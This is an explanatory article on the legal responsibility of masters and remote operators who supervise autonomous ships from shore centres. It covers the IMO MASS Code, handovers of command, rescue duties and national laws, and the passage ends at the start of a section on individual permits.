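# Legal responsibility for people who remotely supervise autonomous ships and AI agents

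## Remote supervision of ships and the kinds of legal responsibility

In remote supervision, a person ashore watches over a ship and takes control when necessary, while software or a distant operator does work that a crew aboard once did. A few commercial vessels already run this way. In May 2026, governments meeting at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first international code for such ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*.

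Maritime law has long held one person, the master, responsible for a ship, and has assumed that the master is aboard. When the master works from a console in another country and software makes some of the steering decisions, lawmakers have to decide again who has which duties, who pays for damage and whom a court can punish. Companies whose staff oversee AI agents (AI systems that take actions to complete tasks with little step-by-step instruction) now face much the same questions, with far less legal history to draw on.

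### The work of a remote operations centre

A remote operations centre is a place away from a ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. In practice it is a room of screens and controls with a data link to the ship. Qualified remote operators run particular functions from there, and the master may work there too. "Remote supervisor" is a convenient general term for a remote operator or a master working from the centre.

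The master checks the voyage plan before departure, and under the MASS Code the navigation system should not use a plan, or a change to one, without the master's approval. At sea, the operators keep watch as officers on a bridge would. They monitor the traffic, the machinery and the data link, and override the software (take over a function it is running) if necessary. Each ship has an operational envelope, a written description of what it can safely do and under which conditions. If the ship can no longer stay inside that envelope, it should enter a fallback state, which its designers have defined in advance, and notify the people ashore. One centre may hand the ship to another, but only one place should have control at any moment.

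*Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, a July 2026 article by Krogness, describes how a shore crew supervises ships in a research project called SEAMLESS. In normal operation, the crew sees only the most critical information about each ship, which lets one crew watch several. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full picture of that vessel. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them. This is the developers' description of their own design, not a record of how crews have coped in difficult conditions.

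The best-documented vessel in service is Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre craft that maps and inspects the seabed. In October 2025 its operator, Reach Subsea, announced in *Reach Remote 1* (2025) that the Norwegian authorities had granted a permit to run it entirely from shore, without a support vessel nearby. British regulators then worked with their Norwegian counterparts to find a legal route for it into UK waters, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Wylie (2026), in *Remotely Controlled Vessel Makes Port Call in Historic Milestone*, reported that it called at Aberdeen in June 2026 while operators controlled it from Norway. The division of labour matters for the law because the firm that sells the ship's services need not employ the person who commands it. Under the plan in Kongsberg's *Reach Remote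 1 Named ‘Ship of the Year 2024’ at SMM*, a separate firm, Massterly, would monitor and control the vessels from a centre in Horten, with one captain able to control several at once, while Reach Subsea dealt with clients and operated the underwater robots.

Cargo ships are further behind. The electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still had two people aboard in July 2026 while it awaited final approval, according to Krogness. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) judges that a large cargo ship crossing an ocean with nobody aboard remains a longer-term prospect; the present market is in small craft that survey and inspect. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Carsten Haagensen (2026), an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East in which one control centre ashore can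 already supervise several uncrewed vessels at the same time.

Remote operation means that someone outside the ship operates one of its functions. Autonomy is a separate question of who decides. Under the MASS Code, a process is autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. A single ship can combine the two. For example, software might avoid traffic in open water, a remote operator might bring the ship into port, and engineers aboard might tend the engine. The ship's approval documents should therefore list, function by function, what is autonomous and what is remote, who or what supervises it, and from where. The arrangement can change between phases of a voyage.

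If a remote operator steers a ship into another vessel, investigators can look for a mistaken command and the person who gave it. If software was steering while the operator watched, they have to determine what the operator could have noticed, how much time there was to act, and whether the controls would have worked.

### The offices and treaties behind the rules

The master commands a ship and is responsible for its safe operation. Under existing safety rules, the owner may not stop the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for the safety of life at sea. Under the MASS Code, every ship still has a human master, who may now be ashore.

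The flag State is the country where a ship is registered. Its duties come from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty on countries' general rights and duties at sea. Under article 94, a flag State must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships, and it must take jurisdiction under its own law over each ship's master, officers and crew. It must also ensure that every ship is in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications. That wording does not expressly require the master to be aboard, which supports the view that the treaty can accommodate command from shore, although its drafters almost certainly did not have such command in mind.

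Three more detailed instruments, all of them IMO's, fill in the general duty:

- SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, sets the technical standards for ships: construction, fire protection, radio, navigation and much else. Flag States survey their ships against it and issue certificates.
- STCW, the 1978 convention on standards of training, certification and watchkeeping, governs what seafarers must know and how they keep watch. It applies to seafarers serving on board seagoing ships, an obvious difficulty for someone who keeps watch from a building.
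- The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes compulsory, concerns the firm behind the ship. It defines the Company (the capital letter is customary) as the owner, or whichever manager or charterer has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The Company must have a written safety management system, and it must name a person ashore with direct access to top management.

The International Safety Management Code is the closest that older shipping law comes to remote supervision. Since the 1990s it has placed duties on people in offices for what happens at sea, but those duties cover how safety is organised and do not extend to commanding ships.

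### An example ship

A hypothetical case can show how these offices interact. A cargo ship of 10,000 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) sails with nobody aboard. It is registered in State A, and its master and remote operators work in a centre in State B. The ship collides with another vessel in the waters of State C.

Reach Remote 1's visit to Aberdeen was a simpler case, since the flag and the centre were both Norwegian and only the waters were foreign. In the example, the flag, the centre and the waters involve three different states. State A must certify the ship and, under the MASS Code, the centre for that ship, so its surveyors, or an organisation acting for it, must inspect a workplace in another country. State B's police, courts and employment law can reach the people at the consoles, but the Code does not give State B a certifying role merely because the centre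 is there. The damage occurs in State C. If the Company has hired a specialist firm to run the centre, as in the Massterly plan, that firm's responsibility must also be determined.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Ask who is responsible for the collision and four different answers may all be correct.

*Operational responsibility* is the duty to run the ship safely. It begins when a person takes command, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, the master in State B holds it, and the Company has its own duty to provide the staff, procedures and equipment needed for safe operation.

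The owner of the other vessel is more interested in *liability to pay*, which often does not fall on the person who made the mistake. An employer is commonly liable for the faults of those who work for it (vicarious liability), an insurer usually covers the shipowner, and separate treaties let the owner limit the amount owed according to the ship's size.

*Criminal or disciplinary exposure* needs separate treatment because an insurer cannot serve a sentence on someone's behalf. A prosecutor may charge the master or an operator personally, and a maritime authority may suspend the certificate that person's career depends on. Whether either can happen depends on national law, and in the example, authorities in three countries might get involved.

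The last sense of responsibility is a firm's *duty to account for its software*. A company that builds, installs or runs the ship's software may have to keep it open to audit and be able to show afterwards how it behaved. A company can meet this duty and still owe money, and it can breach the duty without having caused an accident.

The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose that a faulty software update made the ship misread the other vessel's course. The master was in command and so had operational responsibility, but the owner pays. A prosecutor in State C may find that the master did everything a careful person could have done, and bring no charge. The developer has to produce the records that explain the error. A statute declaring that "the remote supervisor is responsible" would leave most of these responsibilities unassigned, because a court could not tell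 which of the four kinds the legislators meant.

The MASS Code covers the first sense and part of the fourth. Under the Code, the entities that develop, deploy or operate software should have mechanisms for accountability, and the software should be auditable and traceable to them. Logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions where relevant. The data should be preserved for at least 30 days and be available to the flag State and accident investigators on request. These provisions are only part of a duty to account, because the Code does not divide the work among the developer, the Company and the firm running the centre, and it sets no penalty or compensation for a failed audit.

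The Code has no rules on payment or punishment. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that a State, which it does not name, asked for a preamble that stressed liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The preamble the committee adopted does not mention liability.

### How the MASS Code came about, and its legal status

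The work goes back almost a decade. In 2018 three IMO committees, for safety, legal questions and port formalities, each began a "regulatory scoping exercise", as U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) recounts. They went through the existing treaties to find provisions that would block autonomous ships or fail to fit them. For this purpose IMO sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

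1. Seafarers aboard operate the ship, with some automated processes and decision support.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers remain aboard and can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and there are no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship's own operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The safety committee finished its part in 2021. It found problems common to many treaties, including the meaning of "master" and "crew" and the standing of a remote operator. The degrees worked for sorting treaties but suited real voyages less well, since a ship may operate at more than one degree between two ports. The definitions in the finished Code omit the degrees and use the function-by-function description instead.

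The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session, held in London from 13 to 22 May 2026, and invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard wrote that it "entered into force as a non-mandatory code" on that date, which could mislead because no government took on a treaty obligation. The provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". State A can still write them into its own law or make compliance a condition of registration. If it does neither, a court in State C might still consult the Code as evidence of what a careful operator does, although it has no obligation under the Code to do so.

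The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which in general means those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and only where the flag State considers the other applicable rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft. The example ship is well within these limits, but the two Norwegian vessels are not, because a 24-metre craft is far below 500 gross tonnage and a crossing of the Oslofjord is a domestic voyage. The adopting resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, which only partly solves the problem. Much of the everyday experience of remote supervision is coming from vessels that the Code does not automatically cover.

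That complicates the next stage IMO plans, an "experience-building phase" in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works so that the committee can improve it before making it binding. Larger projects will provide some evidence. Japan, for example, told the committee about trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. According to IMO's report of the May session, the committee agreed to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time before discussing a framework for it. One view in the debate was that the target date for a binding code should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Others stressed that many developing countries have few specialists and institutions to oversee such ships.

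Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists, argues in its *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that the harder work starts now. The Code sets goals, but someone has to decide what evidence proves that a particular ship meets them. For instance, they must decide what weather the ship can safely operate in, or how it can detect that it is approaching that limit.

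Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on the binding version would be under way in 2028, along with a possible new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force. The binding version would be adopted by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several unnamed delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested that it enter into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it.

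The committee's next session, its 112th, runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the invitation in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so as of 5 December the session has not yet decided anything. Its provisional tasks include drafting the missing framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data store.

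## Who holds which duty under the international code

Until a binding version exists, State A has only the voluntary MASS Code to help it decide who must do what for the example ship. The Code sets duties for the master, the remote operators, the Company, any outside firm that runs the remote operations centre, and the businesses that make or run the software. The master's duties are the most precise.

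### The master

Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code that IMO adopted, every ship should have a responsible human master, whatever its mode of operation, and that master should have the means to intervene when necessary. A Company that appoints a master but supplies a console that cannot slow the ship has met only the first of these provisions.

The details are in six consecutive items of chapter 14 (14.2.1.10 to 14.2.1.15):

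- The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, in every mode of operation.
- The master may be aboard or at a centre.
- If there are crew or other persons aboard, the master should be there too.
- Several masters may be operationally responsible in the course of one voyage.
- Only one master should be responsible at any given time.
- When command passes to a centre, within one or between two, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to grasp the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

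The first two items are harder to reconcile than they seem. A master aboard a conventional ship remains responsible while asleep because an officer keeps the watch and the bridge is a minute's walk away, whereas a master ashore goes home after a shift. If the master has to be either aboard or at a centre, as the second item reads, a two-week crossing with three shifts a day involves about forty changes of master. If the master can instead be on call at home, it is unclear how they could intervene effectively at night. One view in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) was that repeated changes of master on a watch schedule could make it harder to exercise the master's authority, although ferries commonly work that way. The Code leaves the choice between these arrangements to the Company and the flag State.

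Under paragraph 11.2.3.5, the Company's safety management system should maintain the master's overriding authority to put safety first. At sea, distance gave that authority some protection, but in a remote centre a manager worried about a delivery date can pressure the master in person.

### Remote operators

The Code's definition of a remote operator covers people "employed or engaged" for the work, so it includes a contractor's staff. Operators who manage the ship's operations should be able to interpret what the systems report, check decisions the software has made, and intervene (8.7.1). They should also always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task (8.7.2). Nobody could meet that standard if it were read strictly, because taking over in the middle of an avoiding manoeuvre always carries some risk.

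Other provisions protect the operators. Nobody should give them a task that they cannot do safely from the centre or that the flag State has reserved for people aboard (14.2.2.2). Each ship's minimum safe manning document, which lists the posts that the flag State requires, should show whether someone aboard or a remote operator fills each post. The lines of authority between the two groups should be clear.

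*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on a late draft of the code, finds a contradiction. If autonomy means working without human intervention, and people must nevertheless oversee everything, then a completely autonomous function may not exist in practice. The adopted definition of autonomy weakens this objection because it depends on who or what determines the control actions, and a person can watch over a decision without taking part in it. But a practical problem remains, because good software will not save the owner many staff if someone must always be ready to take over every function.

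### The Company, the centre and the software makers

The Company should extend its safety management system to the ship and every centre involved, and document how tasks are divided among them (5.7.2). It should have procedures for every foreseeable mode of operation, and contingency plans for emergencies handled by people in different places. It should also identify the training and resources its staff need, and consider the emotional pressure and particular stresses of the work (11.2.3).

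If the Company hires a specialist firm to run the centre, the centre normally works under the Company's safety management system, and the flag State checks it when certifying the Company (5.7.4). Under section 11.3, the firm may instead set up its own system, if the flag State is satisfied with it. The firm then needs a document of compliance for itself and a management certificate for each centre, much as a shipping company does under the International Safety Management Code. The firm's system should supplement the Company's, so the Company keeps its own duties.

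The Code does not specify which of the two firms employs the master. If the specialist firm does, the master has overriding authority over the ship but is paid by a business that could lose its contract by annoying the Company. A careful Company would use that contract to bar the firm from penalising a master for a decision made in the interest of safety.

Under either arrangement, a flag State's certificate for the centre covers a single ship (5.3). An attached record describes how the ship is meant to operate, any restrictions on the centre, and the quality of data link that the flag State has accepted. The ship's own papers list the centres approved for it, and changing that list can require a new survey. A centre supervising ships under five flags therefore deals with five administrations. If one of them withdraws a certificate, paragraph 5.6.2 says that administration should review the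 effect on the ship and on any other certificates it has issued to the same centre, but does not mention warning the other four administrations.

At the 2024 meeting of the joint working group, some delegations were uneasy about a flag State exercising oversight inside another country. One pointed out that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag State's territory. According to IMO's report of the meeting, the group saw no need to pursue these concerns because other IMO bodies had already discussed them extensively. IMO's Legal Committee had accepted that the flag State and the host State would need appropriate arrangements between them. The flag State should therefore have an agreement with the host State before its surveyors visit a centre there.

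Paragraph 10.5 gives software makers the duty to keep their software auditable and traceable. It also calls for oversight, impact assessment and due diligence throughout the software's working life. State A has little direct power over the makers because the Code has no certificate for them. The ship, the centre and any specialist firm with its own safety management system do need certificates, which State A can refuse or withdraw. State A influences the makers through the ship, since a software update that may affect compatibility, security or stability can trigger an additional survey of the ship or the centre.

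### A voyage with one handover

Suppose that State B has two centres approved for the example ship. The Company runs one of them, which supervises the ocean passage, and Captain Lind is the master there. A specialist firm runs the other, which supervises the approach to State C, and Captain Moreau is the master there. Leaving shift changes aside, the voyage goes like this:

| Stage | Master | What should happen under the Code |
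|---|---|---|
| Loading, with technicians aboard | A port captain, aboard | The master stays aboard while other people are there |
| Departure, once everyone has left the ship | Lind, at the Company's centre | Lind learns the ship's condition before taking command |
| Ocean passage | Lind | Operators keep watch, and only one location has control |
| Briefing before the handover | Lind | Moreau gets the time and information to prepare |
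| Approach to State C | Moreau, at the specialist firm's centre | Only Moreau's centre has control |
| Collision | Moreau | Moreau arranges help for the other vessel |

A pilot would complicate the approach. The Code defines third parties (4.40) to include "pilots or other persons on board". Read literally, 14.2.1.12 therefore requires Moreau to be aboard whenever a pilot is, which defeats much of the purpose of commanding from shore. State A could read "persons" more narrowly, or State C could allow the pilot to work from shore, but the Code does not settle the question.

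Command and control both pass between Lind and Moreau. Command is the master's responsibility for the ship, which paragraph 14.2.1.15 covers, and control is the ability to send the ship orders. Under paragraph 18.2.5, the two centres should be able to exchange and synchronise all the necessary information, only one place should be able to exercise control at a time, and the ship should remain under control throughout the transfer. The centre and the ship should both show clearly where control lies. But the Code does not require command and control to pass together, or specify when command passes.

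The handover could go wrong if the data link switches to the specialist firm's centre at 02:00 while Moreau is still reading Lind's notes and has not accepted command. At 02:04 a fishing vessel turns across the bow. Moreau should not take responsibility before understanding the situation, so Lind is still the master. But Lind's console stopped sending orders at 02:00, as it should to prevent two centres from steering at once. Until Moreau accepts command, Lind cannot intervene and no one is in command at the centre that can, even though all the equipment has worked as designed.

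Other failures are simpler. Both consoles might stay live and send contradictory orders. Moreau might accept command after a hurried briefing and find out about a faulty radar too late. Or the Company might transfer control of the ship to a third centre that the ship's papers do not list.

A written procedure can prevent the 02:04 problem, and the Company is responsible for ensuring that both centres follow the same one. Control should stay with Lind until Moreau accepts command, and a single recorded action should then transfer both control and command. This is harder in an emergency. If a fire alarm empties Lind's centre, paragraph 18.2.5 still calls for a safe transfer, and paragraph 14.2.1.15 still calls for Moreau to have enough time to prepare. The ship can satisfy both only by entering a fallback state until Moreau is ready, which may be difficult in a crowded strait.

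In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz recommends that IMO use the experience-building phase to test transfers between centres, degraded data links and attempts to intervene under time pressure. Near misses and unsuccessful interventions may teach regulators more than routine voyages. This is good advice because a failed handover with no other ships nearby causes no casualty, so casualty counts would miss it.

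### The duty to rescue people

Moreau's duty after the collision comes from a binding treaty. Under article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag State must require its masters to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, to go to people in distress with all possible speed where that can reasonably be expected, and to assist the other ship, its crew and its passengers after a collision. The duty is limited where helping would seriously endanger the master's own ship, crew or passengers. If nobody is aboard, only serious danger to the ship can limit it.

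Chapter 21 of the Code turns this into requirements for the ship and the centre. They should have a ship-specific plan that enables the master to help, and any rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew. People picked up should have safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety, and a way to communicate with a centre. A flag State can waive this chapter when it approves a ship, but its approval cannot waive article 98. If a ship were approved without any means of rescue, its master would still have the duty but no equipment to perform it. Leite Neves da Luz argues that a remote master must be able to make the ship perform the acts that international law assigns to masters, which a formal appointment alone cannot ensure.

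Suppose the ship picks up four people from the other vessel. Under 14.2.1.12, the master should be aboard when the ship is carrying people, but Moreau, the master, is in an office in another country. On a literal reading of the Code, Moreau would be in breach as soon as the ship picked them up.

The drafters are unlikely to have meant this, and the context supports a narrower reading. The rule appears among the principles for safe manning, which mainly concern how a flag State plans a ship's complement in advance. The provision that survivors should be able to communicate with a centre makes most sense if the people in charge are still ashore. SOLAS offers an analogy in article IV, under which people whom the master was obliged to take aboard do not count in deciding whether a provision of that convention applies to the ship. The article does not govern the Code, but State A could adopt the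 same approach in its own law.

Under the narrower reading, Moreau is not in breach, but the survivors are no better off. The stated purpose of having the master aboard is the safety of personnel and operations, and four cold and possibly injured people need someone with them more than a technician does. The rescue plan should therefore specify who will go out to the ship and how soon.

One of the four might be the other vessel's captain, who is qualified and already aboard. The joint working group discussed a similar case for ships with crew. One view was that a person aboard with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks while the data link was down, and another was that qualifications alone would not be enough. The rescued captain is a much weaker candidate than that person, being a stranger to the ship who has just come out of the water after a collision with it. If the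 Company sends out a captain to take command, the conditions for a proper transfer do not strictly apply, because paragraph 14.2.1.15 covers transfers of command to a centre, within a centre or between centres, but not from a centre to the ship.

### How IMO settled on one master

IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session* (2023) records that a group drawn from the safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed in April 2023, well before the Code was finished, that every ship should have a human master. The group also agreed that the master might not need to be aboard, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else was on board.

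Some participants remained wary of a master ashore. In May 2024, one delegation argued that the International Safety Management Code, as drafted, implied a master aboard, and that moving responsibility ashore without clear conditions could undermine the existing rules. *MASS*, an article by ship captain Elsayed for the Nautical Institute, treats the location of the master and crew as a critical safety concern and calls for adequate crewing as a precaution, even at the experimental stage. The adopted rule works as a compromise because it allows an empty ship to have its master ashore but ensures that any people aboard still have a master with them if the data link fails.

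IMO's Code allows several people to command one ship in turn. It has no express rule on whether one person may command several ships at the same time, a question IMO postponed. The 2023 group supported allowing this in principle and left the conditions to the committees. Two years later the detailed discussion had not taken place, according to a draft paper reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft's listed sponsors included Germany, the United Kingdom, and international federations of shipmasters and transport workers. It recommended leaving the subject to the experience-building phase. Much of its wording on the master reappears almost unchanged in the adopted Code.

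For now, each flag State has to decide whether to accept one captain for several ships, as planned for the Reach Remote vessels. A centre that operates several ships should have a manning document for each ship and a joint plan, approved by every flag State concerned, for watchkeeping and other tasks (5.9.4).

IMO also left delegation largely open. In 2024 the joint working group agreed that a master may delegate certain tasks but not overriding responsibility and authority. The group had a list of treaty provisions on the master, which IMO's secretariat had compiled to help identify the roles that could pass to someone else. But in May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed that there was no need for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage", according to IMO's report of the session.

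This restraint has some merit. Masters have long left watches to their officers, and any list written in 2026 would have rested on very few voyages. But masters and officers at sea share a long professional tradition about what a master may leave to others, and remote operations centres have hardly begun to develop one. The Company will have to write its own list for the example ship. Some entries are easy, since under the Code the master approves the voyage plan and must see to rescue. It is less clear whether Moreau may leave an avoiding manoeuvre entirely to an operator.

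The list also has to cover tasks given to software. The Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or ..." (4.1). Here, "responsible" describes who or what does a task. The definition cannot give software a legal duty, because paragraph 8.7.3 still calls for a responsible human master.

### The case for and against a single responsible human

The best argument for a single master is practical. Two ships heading towards each other at 15 knots each close a nautical mile in two minutes, too little time to settle who is in charge. Other ships, ports and rescue services also need to know who has authority. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already attaches qualified command and the duty of rescue to the master, so abolishing the office would mean reopening the convention. A master with real authority can also refuse an unsafe order from the Company, which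 a group of operators with shared responsibility might find harder.

However, a remote master may control little despite the title. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to discharge it. A master aboard can look out of the window, go down to the engine room or wake another officer, while Moreau depends on sensors someone else chose, software someone else wrote and a data link a third business may run. Moreau is also the easiest person to identify when something goes wrong, which may tempt everyone else to take their own duties less seriously. Frequent changes of command make this worse, because a master who takes over for eight hours knows less about a ship than one who has lived aboard for months.

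These objections support limiting what the master is responsible for more than they support dividing the command. A second responsible person at 02:04 would only have added to the confusion. The Company should have had a better handover procedure, which would have prevented the confusion.

The Code's more serious weakness is that it has no rule for the master's responsibility when the means to intervene fail. Paragraph 14.2.1.10 keeps the master responsible "at all times", with no exception for a master whose console has stopped working. A State that writes the Code into its own law could add an exception. The master would then answer only for what the available information, time and controls made possible, and the Company would answer for failing to provide them.

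## How national laws define the remote supervisor

The MASS Code is voluntary, so it places no binding duties on Captain Moreau, who commanded the example ship when it collided. A court would look for the captain's duties in national law, starting with the law of State A, where the ship is registered. That law may well predate the idea of commanding a ship from an office.

National laws treat the remote supervisor in four main ways. The United Kingdom relies on a definition of "master" that does not specify where the master is. France and Russia have added new categories of vessel and staff to their legal codes. Norway and South Korea approve ships or projects individually. The United States has kept crewing statutes written for ships with people aboard. In practice the methods overlap, since the UK and France also depend heavily on individual approvals.

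### Stretching the word "master"

*Part XIII Supplemental* of the UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines "master" to include "every person (except a pilot) having command or charge of a ship". This definition does not require the master to be aboard. If State A had the same definition, its officials could accept Moreau as master without new legislation.

The master's existing duties would then apply to Moreau immediately. Under section 92 of the Act, a master whose ship has been in a collision must give the other ship whatever help is practicable, stay by it until it needs no more help, and tell its master the names of their own ship and its ports. Under section 100, the owner must take all reasonable steps to ensure the ship is operated safely. A court can impose a fine or up to two years in prison for failing to help after a collision or for breaching the owner's duty.

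Section 92 still works fairly well when the master is ashore. Moreau can keep the ship close to the other vessel, report its name by radio and call the rescue services, and the word "practicable" allows for what a ship without a crew cannot do. Section 105, which lets a master have anyone aboard restrained if safety or good order requires it, works less well. If one of the four people rescued after the collision attacked another, Moreau would have the power to order a restraint, but there would be nobody on the ship to carry it out.

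Other documents are also written on the assumption that the master is aboard. *Shipboard Management*, a professional text, takes it as given that a master's absence would at least breach the ship's safe manning certificate. So even if State A reads "master" broadly enough to include someone who is not aboard, it must also issue a manning certificate that lists the master's post as filled from a remote centre. Otherwise the ship will breach its certificate whenever it sails.

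The British wording could also give a ship two masters at once, because it covers "every person" with "command or charge". The MASS Code calls for only one at a time. In the failed handover at 02:04, Lind still had command, but the specialist firm's centre had control. If an operator there had steered around the fishing vessel, that operator would arguably have had charge of the ship and so been a second master under the statute.

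The textbook *International Law of the Shipmaster* quotes an older British definition, from the Harbours, Docks, and Piers Clauses Act 1847, that would fit the Code better. It refers to "the person" with command or charge "for the time being", which points to one individual at any moment. The book also cites a US appeals court ruling that a master must be in command in fact as well as in name. Under that test, a court might find that the ship had no master at 02:04, because Lind's console was dead and Moreau had not accepted command.

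Whatever the legal definition, a ship still needs a certificate before it can go to sea. In the UK, the third edition of the Workboat Code covers commercial craft under 24 metres and has an annex on remotely operated vessels. *Charting the future* (2026), a review of the rules by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that nearly ten uncrewed vessels have met the annex's requirements. By comparison, 35 applicants have completed the individual assessment process in MGN 664, an official notice on certifying vessels that use innovative technology. Most of the British approvals have therefore come through individual assessment, although the UK's legal definition is flexible.

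Stephenson Harwood says its clients now work with uncrewed vessels of 14 to nearly 40 metres. The longer ones are too big for the Workboat Code, and many are too small for the MASS Code. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency has confirmed that owners may use the MASS Code as guidance for vessels in this gap. This guidance helps engineers design consoles, but it does not give courts a rule for deciding who was in charge.

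### New categories in French and Russian law

France started with an ordinance of 13 October 2021, which the government made under powers delegated by parliament. The ordinance created a category of small craft called maritime drones, separate from ships, and an experimental regime for autonomous ships. The Council of State's *Draft decree laying down the procedures for implementing Order No 2021-1330* (2024) contains the practical rules. The government issued the decree in May 2024 as No 2024-461.

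The draft defines two jobs for drones:

- A *drone operator* steers the craft by hand or, when it is running automatically, monitors its track. The operator must remain able to change that track at any time, and to communicate with nearby vessels and the maritime authorities.
- A *drone captain* exercises command, including over any operators, and must meet the same conditions as an operator.

This definition describes supervision much better than the British phrase "command or charge". Under it, an operator who leaves the console while the software steers has plainly stopped doing the job, and a court does not have to decide whether watching software counts as having charge.

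The owner or the business operating the drone must ensure that its operators hold a certificate and have had the manufacturer's training for that type of craft. Before registration, officials check the drone's papers and may inspect the drone and its remote centre. Anyone who operates a drone without the certificate or the training faces a fifth-class fine, which the French Penal Code generally caps at €1,500. The fine is small compared with the cost of a commercial survey, though it might deter a hobbyist.

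Under the draft's timetable, the certificate became compulsory in late 2025, 18 months after publication. In December 2025, France notified the European Union of further rules on operating drones, the *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024* (2025) from DGAMPA, the country's maritime affairs directorate.

The example ship cannot qualify as a drone under French law. A drone must be between 1 and 16 metres long, below 100 gross tonnage and no faster than 20 knots, and it may not carry people or cargo. Its kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed) must also be below 300 kilojoules, so a drone that travels at 20 knots must weigh less than about 5.7 tonnes.

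Any larger craft that runs remotely or by its own systems is an autonomous ship, whether or not seafarers are aboard. For these ships, the draft extends the regulations on seafarers to remote staff, including anyone who remotely carries out work directly linked to the ship's operation, from navigation and cargo stowage to repairs. Remote operators must have the required qualifications. But the draft has no equivalent of the drone captain for autonomous ships, so France has defined the remote commander in most detail for the craft that can do the least damage. Moreau's position would depend on the ordinary French law on ships' captains.

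Russia's rules extend to full-sized ships. Federal Law No. 294 of July 2023 amended the country's shipping codes and took effect on 1 September 2024. According to cirspb.ru's *Changes in the Russian Merchant Shipping Code* (2024), the amendments define fully autonomous and semi-autonomous ships and include rules on crews, permits and responsibility. They also let an owner delegate some powers to a specialist ship manager.

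The Russian term for the supervisors is the "external crew". According to PortNews' *Правительство утвердило требования к организациям, которые могут дистанционно управлять безэкипажными судами* (2024), the government requires an organisation that runs uncrewed ships on owners' behalf to have a certificate of its authority to do the work, communications equipment that works continuously, and an external crew staffed as the shipping codes require. If Russian law governed the example, the specialist firm that employs Moreau would therefore have public duties as well as any contractual duties to the Company. The MASS Code imposes comparable duties on such a firm only if the firm sets up its own safety management system.

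Kharchenko's *Autonomous Navigation in the Russian Federation* (2024) lists the subordinate rules: four government decrees, twelve orders from the transport ministry and two from the tax agency. Among other things, they cover logbooks, certification of the remote crew and a minimum safe manning certificate for that crew. They all expire on 1 September 2030. IMO aims to bring a binding code into force on 1 January 2032, so even if it meets that date, Russia will have to extend its rules or go 16 months without them.

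The practical experience comes from two 200-metre ferries that sail 518 nautical miles between the Russian ports of Ust-Luga and Baltiysk. Kharchenko reports that by October 2024 each had run remotely for more than 1,500 hours. The ferries are much closer in size to the example ship than a 24-metre survey craft is. However, their classification covers remote control at sea but manual control, with decision support, in narrow straits and port entrances, so the external crew has not had to handle the most crowded waters, where the example ship collided.

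Other countries are also amending their codes. *Merchant Shipping Code Amended to Enable Autonomous Vessel Operations*, from Azerbaijan's Ministry of Digital Development and Transport, describes changes the country made under a plan approved in February 2026. If each country uses its own terms, a supervisor's legal position may change when the ship crosses a border.

Suppose State A has copied the Russian approach and its law names Moreau as head of the external crew, while State C's collision statute refers only to the master. State C's police board the empty ship and have to decide who its master is. They might decide that it is Moreau, who was in command, and Moreau would then have duties under State C's law that are not in the job description at home. Or they might conclude that the ship had no master, which would put State A in breach of article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of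 the Sea and could give State C grounds to detain the ship. State A can avoid most of this confusion by declaring in its statute that the head of the external crew is the ship's master for the purposes of every treaty and every foreign law. The declaration would not bind State C's courts, but they would at least know whom State A had put in charge.

### Permits for individual ships

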